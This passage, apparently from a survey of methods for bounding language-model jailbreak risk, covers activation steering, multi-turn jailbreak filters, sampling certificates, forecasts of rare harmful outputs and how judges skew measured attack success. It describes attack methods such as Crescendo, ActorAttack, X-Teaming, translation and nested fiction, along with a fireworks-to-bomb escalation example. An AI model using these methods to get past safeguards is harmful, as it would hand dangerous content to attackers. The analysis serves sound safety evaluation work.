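During generation the later scores don't exist yet, so a small neural network has to predict the value from the current activation. Karnik and Bansal train it on finished replies with the rule

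V(z_t) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z_t) + γ·min{ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})}.

Setting γ to 1 gives the calculation in the table. They set γ to 0.99, which makes the warning weaker the further a token is from the offensive one. If the offensive token scored −0.1 and every token before it scored 0.4, the value would be negative for the 22 tokens before the offensive token and positive for all earlier ones.

They also trained a simpler version that predicts only the score of the finished reply. In the example, it would learn a value of 0.3 for all four tokens and never raise an alarm.

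BRT-Align can also steer activations. It changes an activation only when the value is at or below a threshold. It then tries random vectors up to a maximum length and adds the one that gives the highest predicted value. Because the defender does the steering, it doesn't matter whether any prompt could produce the resulting activation.

Karnik and Bansal describe these changes as minimal, but for Qwen2-1.5B they allowed changes of length up to 100, while the longest activation they recorded at that layer was 80. A change that large can replace most of what the activation represented. In an example from Llama 2 7B, steering turned a violent continuation into an invitation to imagine being "a 5000mm snowstorm".

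### Tests on five open-weight models

Karnik and Bansal trained on prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts and replies, and tested on other BeaverTails prompts and two more datasets, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. They compared BRT-Align with SAP, which encloses safe activations in a flat-sided region, and RE-Control, which trains a different value function and adjusts activations to increase its value.

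On Llama 2 7B, the version of BRT-Align that uses the backward rule flagged 98.5% of offensive replies and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. SAP flagged almost all replies, whether offensive or not, and RE-Control flagged almost none.

Wrongly flagging a quarter of inoffensive replies produces many false alarms. About 14% of Llama 2's replies to the BeaverTails prompts were offensive, so at these rates roughly six in ten warnings would be wrong. Some of the errors may come from the scoring, because the test counted a reply as offensive only if its final score was zero or less. It would count the four-token reply above as inoffensive, and a correct early warning about that reply as a false alarm.

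The backward rule gave earlier warnings than the simpler version on all five models. Its first alarm came, on average, between token 7.4 (Falcon-7B) and token 12.3 (gpt-oss-20b), compared with tokens 10.1 and 28.9 for the simpler version. Karnik and Bansal say it warns of harm 7 to 10 tokens in advance, but these figures count from the start of the reply. The lead time also depends on where the offensive text began, which they don't report.

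For the steering test, they took prompts that produced offensive replies without steering. The table gives the share of replies that became inoffensive.

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final score only | BRT-Align, backward rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
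| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The gains are smaller over all prompts because most replies were already inoffensive. The overall rate rose from 90.1% to 95.9% for Llama 2 and from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b. The same tweet classifier was used for the training scores and the evaluation, so part of the improvement may come from replies that it wrongly rates as inoffensive.

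SAP's weak results may be partly due to its flat boundaries. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a later method, steers activations away from unsafe regions. Replacing its curved boundaries with flat ones more than tripled the rate of harmful replies.

### Why BRT-Align does not bound jailbreak risk

The classifier detects offensive language, which is a poor proxy for harm. UltraSafety consists of 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, yet the classifier rated 96% of Llama 2's unsteered replies to them as safe. It would rate a politely worded route for synthesizing a dangerous substance as safe. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge this limit and note that anyone can substitute a different classifier.

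The calculation also doesn't model an attacker. Karnik and Bansal define their tube as the states from which harm follows whatever the defender does, but they compute the value with no intervention. They call it a worst-case value, although it is the worst moment on a single path, not the worst path an attacker could choose. A conversation can have a high value and still be one message away from a jailbreak. They leave testing against attackers who adapt to the system to future work.

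The value is also a learned estimate and assumes greedy decoding. Harm may not follow a negative value and may still follow a positive one, so BRT-Align gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on exposure. It is better understood as an early-warning classifier, and the tests suggest it is a fairly good one for offensive language.

### Conversations that drift into danger

An attacker can spread a jailbreak over several messages. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) gives an example in which a chatbot refuses to explain how to make fireworks and bombs. The user then asks about working for a fireworks company, how fireworks are made and how the process differs from making a bomb. When the user finally asks for both processes, the chatbot complies. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*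 (2026) describes such a conversation as a hidden state that can cross a safety boundary even if no single prompt is adversarial.

*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes measuring risk by the length of the shortest conversation that leads to a harmful output. In the backward analysis, this is the smallest number of turns for which the attacker's tube contains the starting state. The length of any conversation that produces a harmful output is an upper bound on this number.

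Hu and colleagues try to keep the conversation out of the tube altogether. A separate program turns each message into a vector, and a neural network updates the state x after each turn from the previous state and the user's new query, u. A second network, h(x, u), predicts the danger of answering that query. It subtracts the probability of the likeliest safe rating from the probability of an unsafe one, so a negative result means safe. The barrier function is

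φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η,

where u ranges over every reasonable next query and η is a safety margin. This maximum brings in the attacker that BRT-Align leaves out. If φ(x) is negative, no reasonable query can produce a harmful reply at the next turn.

A safe reply isn't enough, because it can still leave the conversation in a state where the next query elicits a harmful one. Hu and colleagues therefore aim for an invariant set, a set of safe states that no reasonable query can lead out of. They prove that a model is safe in this sense if, at every turn, φ is negative and stays negative after every reasonable next query.

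Because nobody can check every reasonable query, Hu and colleagues train the network on the assumption that the queries in their collection of attacks are the worst possible ones at each turn. In use, the system evaluates h only for the query the user sent, rather than calculating the maximum, and blocks the query if h + η is zero or more. The theorem would give an upper bound on exposure if the networks were accurate and the assumption held, but neither is proven.

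Small differences in the predictor's score can decide whether the filter blocks a query. In one example, an attacker who wants instructions for a bank robbery begins by asking about heist films. The predictor gives −0.56 and −0.62 for the first two queries, then −0.0010, −0.0011 and −0.22 for the next three. The sixth query, which asks for a complete robbery plan, gets 0.0002, and the filter blocks it. A query about a scene in a film gets −0.0009 and passes. Hu and colleagues used a margin of 0.001 in their main tests, which would have blocked the film query too.

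The table gives attack success rates without and with the filter at that margin. Crescendo, ActorAttack and Opposite-day are multi-turn methods. Crescendo escalates gradually from harmless requests, and ActorAttack builds a conversation around people or things connected with the harmful topic.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 23.5% | 78.5% → 37.5% |
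| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 18.0% | 40.5% → 15.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.5% → 1.5% | 38.0% → 15.5% | 33.0% → 12.0% |

Hu and colleagues had trained the filter only on conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it transfers well between models. But the filter also blocked harmless questions, which lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.0% to 46.7%.

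The filter transfers less well between attacks. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran seven multi-turn attacks against Llama 3.1 8B. The filter reduced the average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. It cut the success rate of ActorAttack from 45.0% to 7.5%, and that of ICON, which presents requests in an authoritative context, from 86.7% to 7.5%. But X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and carry out the attack together, still succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% without the filter.

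Miah and colleagues tested the filter as a competitor to their own defence, which had an average rate of 14.5%. Their defence trains the model to look for signs of manipulation across the conversation. Even so, if the filter had kept conversations in an invariant set, no attack made of reasonable queries would have worked. The successful attacks give a lower bound on exposure and show that the theorem's conditions did not hold for this system.

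### Certificates for random conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a randomly generated conversation turns harmful. For each harmful goal, they collect 100 related but milder questions and link pairs that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A conversation is a random sequence of these questions, without repeats. In one version, it follows the links and ends near the harmful goal. In another, it tends to move closer to the goal when the model answers and further away when the model refuses.

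They ran 50 conversations for each combination of goal and generation method, and used GPT-4o to judge whether any reply revealed the harmful information. They then used the number of harmful conversations to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation is harmful. The table shows the median lower and upper limits for conversations that adapt to refusals, across 28 goals in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime.

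| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0.0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest median, at 72.1% to 93.5% on cybercrime, when the questions came in random order and some had jailbreak text in front. Models often refused a question when it came alone but answered it in the middle of a conversation, even if the other questions had little to do with it.

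The intervals are wide because the samples are small. Even with no harmful conversations in 50, the upper limit is 7.1%. Wang and colleagues call the intervals certificates, but the intervals do not cover an attacker who plans each question, and neither do the sampling guarantees for reachable sets.

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed test conversations underestimate risk, but their evidence for this is mixed. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit exceeded the success rate of single questions by more than five percentage points in 95 of what appear to be 160 combinations of goal and method. It exceeded the success rate of fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 16.

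### Certificates for worst-case edits

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study the worst case instead of the average. In their model, the attacker sees the conversation so far at each turn and can then change up to five characters of a reference message. If every turn stays safe with probability at least p against the worst such edit, then k turns all stay safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this guarantee falls to 60% for ten turns and 36% for twenty.

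To improve on it, Liu and colleagues group conversation states into clusters and treat turns within a cluster separately from moves between clusters. Suppose turns within a cluster are safe 98% of the time and moves between clusters 70% of the time. The guaranteed chance that a twenty-turn conversation with three moves stays safe is then 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 24%. Applying the 70% to every turn would give less than 0.1%. The gain depends on limiting the number of moves, so it shrinks if an attacker can force one at every turn.

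Their other refinement doesn't work as they describe it. They call a conversation persistent if, with probability at least β, each turn is safe and also keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. They conclude that when β is greater than p, the worst-case probability of a safe turn, β^k is a better guarantee than p^k. But every turn that meets both conditions is safe, so by their own definitions β can't be greater than p.

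The table compares their combined guarantee with the share of conversations that stayed safe under a Crescendo-style attack.

| Model | Guaranteed safe, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Guaranteed safe, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
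| Llama 2 7B Chat | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

A guarantee that at least 55% of conversations are safe means that at most 45% are harmful. Liu and colleagues estimated the underlying probabilities from 100 samples per cluster, so the guarantee is a statistical estimate of the worst case, not a proof. It also covers only small edits to the reference messages. Crescendo writes entirely new messages, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the measured rates don't test the guarantee. They also cite X-Teaming's success rates of 96% to 98% against leading models, far above 45%.

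Liu and colleagues suggest that companies could use the results to limit conversation length. By their formula, a company that wants to keep at least 90% of conversations safe can allow up to five turns when β is 0.98. They measured a β of 0.79 for Llama 2, which is too low to allow even one turn.

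## What red-teaming samples can bound

A successful jailbreak proves that a model is exposed, but red-teaming can also put an upper bound on how often the model gives unsafe replies. If testers draw prompts at random from a stated source, such as last month's traffic or a program that writes attacks, and every reply is safe, they can use simple statistics to calculate that bound for prompts from the same source. Unlike the proofs about attention layers, this test can include the chatbot's filters and covers full replies in any wording.

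### What a clean test proves

The sampling theorem for reachable sets, applied only to unsafe replies, gives the limit for a test with no failures. After n independent clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the value of p at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean result, falls to 5%. That value is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

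This limit is weak at the scale of a popular chatbot, because a rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows up to 10,000 failures in ten million similar queries. Testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The trials must also be independent. Sending 30 random prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but even if all of them are clean, up to 9.5% of the prompts in the source could still fail every time.

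Some common software calculates confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a popular method that gives the wrong interval when every observed attack failed. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, so every new sample also contains only failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which studies repeated jailbreak attempts, gives the exact upper limit for such a case as 3.6%, which is the value for 100 trials when the tester splits the 5% error between both ends of the interval. The one-sided formula above gives 3.0%.

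### Forecasting the worst prompts

Recording only whether each prompt produced harm in a test discards information, because a prompt that is refused once may still have a large chance of producing a harmful reply, as the trees of possible replies in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* showed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They measure p for a few hundred prompts and forecast the highest p among many thousands.

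They first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for large ψ

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The worst prompt in n typically sits where S is 1/n, so its score is

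Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this last step with the wrong sign on b, but the correct sign follows from the line before. In terms of the probability p, the formula means that −log p for the worst prompt falls as a power of n. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.03% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1.8%. The value of −log p has halved, from about 8 to about 4, and the formula predicts that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. That gives a probability of about 14% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who saw nothing above 1.8% in testing would therefore have good reason to expect prompts with much higher elicitation probabilities after release.

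To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against results from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For the chance of at least one harmful output, they checked against up to 500,000. The table expresses the forecasts' average errors as factors and compares them with the errors of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

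| Quantity forecast | Typical error, tail fit | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

A minority of very poor forecasts accounts for much of the error in the first row, since 72% of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten. The tail fit was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

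For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because sampling replies would have taken much more compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and the method correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. But a reply can contain the keyword without giving instructions that work.

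These forecasts are useful estimates, but they are not upper bounds. They have no stated confidence level, and about a third of the forecasts in the first row were too low. They also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they tested it only up to a thousandfold increase.

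The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when harmful replies are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model so that it writes harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the steered copy. Suppose half of the steered copy's replies are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would produce one harmful reply per 10,000 samples on average. Their technique requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

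They also had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with one of the rewordings. A very low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are also unlikely to get a harmful reply.

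Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. Because they split the set at random, nearly every request had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of the same requests, but not whether it can predict the effect of new requests.

### Outputs too rare to sample

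Earlier work on very rare outputs used much smaller models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed these models random text from eight sources and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice, using tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion inputs per source, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

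One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how much the search oversamples them. Another fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extends it to values that none of those inputs produced. Its main method splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 activations give more than four billion combinations. Both groups were more accurate than plain sampling, and the search methods were the most accurate. But Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second group because it doesn't need to find an input that produces the token, as search methods and red-teamers do.

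Jones et al. and Angell et al. have since estimated rare harmful behaviour in much larger models. Parulekar and Liu returned to the three small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), using a method that breaks one rare event into several more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, their program keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and makes new variations of them.

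In tests, the search methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. The method that combines parts of activations tended to overestimate. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best-scoring method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. Overestimating is the safer error in a safety test, but a method that usually gives high estimates still doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

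### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can also try the same request many times. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate over a set of requests grows more slowly, because some requests are much harder than others.

Suppose one prompt works 10% of the time and another works 0.1% of the time. After 50 attempts at each, the chances of at least one success are 99.5% and 4.9%, for an average of 52%. The same calculation using the average success rate of 5.05% would give 92.5%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average follows a power law when enough prompts have very low chances of success. Llama 3 8B had too few such prompts, and its average did not follow a power law.

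Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this pattern into a forecast. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that succeed within N attempts is then about

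1 − c·N^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If testers have already measured a share A after n attempts, they can use

1 − (1 − A)·(n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that took each request's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12 points, because it put the chance of success at zero for every request that had not yet succeeded.

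The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse on the first try than one that adds text written by a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the random attack had overtaken the other, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

The formula's predicted success rate has to approach 100% as attempts increase, because the formula gives every request some chance of success. In the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never did in 100, and a single beta curve could not fit both groups. The paper's modified formula allows some requests to have no chance of success. But a request with a 1-in-10,000 chance would fail all 100 attempts 99% of the time, so the data can't distinguish impossible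 requests from difficult ones. A forecast for a million attempts would depend mostly on which formula the tester assumed.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts work. A jailbreak that works 80% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but it succeeds on all ten only 11% of the time. The stricter measure matters for a long project that requires a harmful answer at every stage, although an attacker who can retry each stage doesn't need that much reliability.

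### When two success rates are comparable

A success rate estimates a definite quantity only if the testers specify what counts as harm, which requests they drew, and what the attacker could do. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only when these specifications match and both measurements are accurate. One study they cite reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an older one, but the researchers had let the new attack choose the best of 392 replies to each request and gave the older attack only one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking whether a new attack beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

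The requests in a red-teaming sample may not be harmful. One widely used set included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

Judges cause further trouble, even when their overall accuracy is the same for both models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

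(share of harmful replies caught) × α + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models succeed. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

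Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the replies with three judges: a keyword judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a Qwen3 judge that rated how specific and convincing each reply was. The table gives average success rates for four of the attacks.

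| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |

Translation ranked as the best of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's replies to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had no independent labels for the other replies, so we can't tell which judge was wrong in the remaining disagreements.

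Changing the number of attempts had a similar effect. On one model, rewriting scored 32 percentage points higher than the science-fiction story when rewriting could generate up to 25 replies and the story only one. When both could generate five and rewriting was limited to a single line of search, rewriting scored 50 points lower.

### The same attack under another system prompt

A confidence limit also applies only to the system prompts tested. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack the same and changed only the system prompt, using five personality descriptions that were not meant to affect safety. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of requests with the default prompt but on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. But another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54%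 to 2% under one of the descriptions.

Everyday role prompts had large effects too. On Llama 2 13B, telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised one attack's success rate from 14% to 64%, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered the rate to 4%. Harmful requests sent without a jailbreak failed under all of the prompts, so a test with only plain requests would have missed the difference.

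Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. But if the default and the five personality prompts were equally safe and their rates differed slightly by chance, at least one personality would still have a higher rate than the default about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes is better evidence, though all seven models are fairly old and newer ones may be more consistent.

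A company that lets customers write their own system prompts would therefore need to include a random sample of those prompts in its test. Even then, attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than results from fixed test sets suggest. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

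### Expert hours, bounties and system cards

The institute also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads its red team, says it took 10 minutes for one model and 7 hours for another, released about six months apart. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. A model's general capability is only weakly related to how well it resists jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improved resistance to deliberate engineering.

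If a skilled team breaks the model in 7 hours, that time is an upper bound on the effort required, which gives a lower bound on the model's exposure. We can't tell from this result how quickly another team, or the same team with a better method, could succeed.

The time to a first success also depends heavily on luck. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of work, a single search that takes 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time between 2 and 276 hours. Under the same assumption, if the institute's 40-fold difference comes from one search per model, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Safeguards have probably improved, since the longer times appear in more than one test, but the factor of 40 is a rough estimate.

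A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, brings in more people and methods. Each valid report sets a lower bound on exposure. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because the reward may be too small or participants may need more time. In Anthropic's public test, for example, no one fully succeeded in the first five days. If successes arrived at a constant rate, those five days would put the rate below 0.6 a day at 95% confidence. That means fewer than 1.2 expected successes over the next two days, but there were four. People learn as they search, so the formula for independent trials can be badly wrong for a bounty.

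The table applies the same distinctions to published figures.

| Published figure | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested | A lower bound on each system's exposure |
| Its experts needed 7 hours to break one model | An upper bound on the effort that model requires |
| Gray Swan puts the chance that one attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons | An estimate for Gray Swan's mix of attacks |
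| FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and estimated a cost above $14,000 | An observation and an estimate for one set of tools |
| Nobody passed Anthropic's full test in five days | An observation about those participants |

None of these figures is an upper bound on exposure. Joint red-teaming by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, which gives the developers problems to fix but doesn't show how many remain.

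Developers also publish red-teaming results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Angell and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of extensive testing before release. A success rate in a system card gives an upper bound on the failure rate only if the developer drew the prompts at random and reports their source, the number of independent trials and the judge's error rate. The number of different requests also matters, because thousands of attempts at a few dozen requests reveal little about untested ones.
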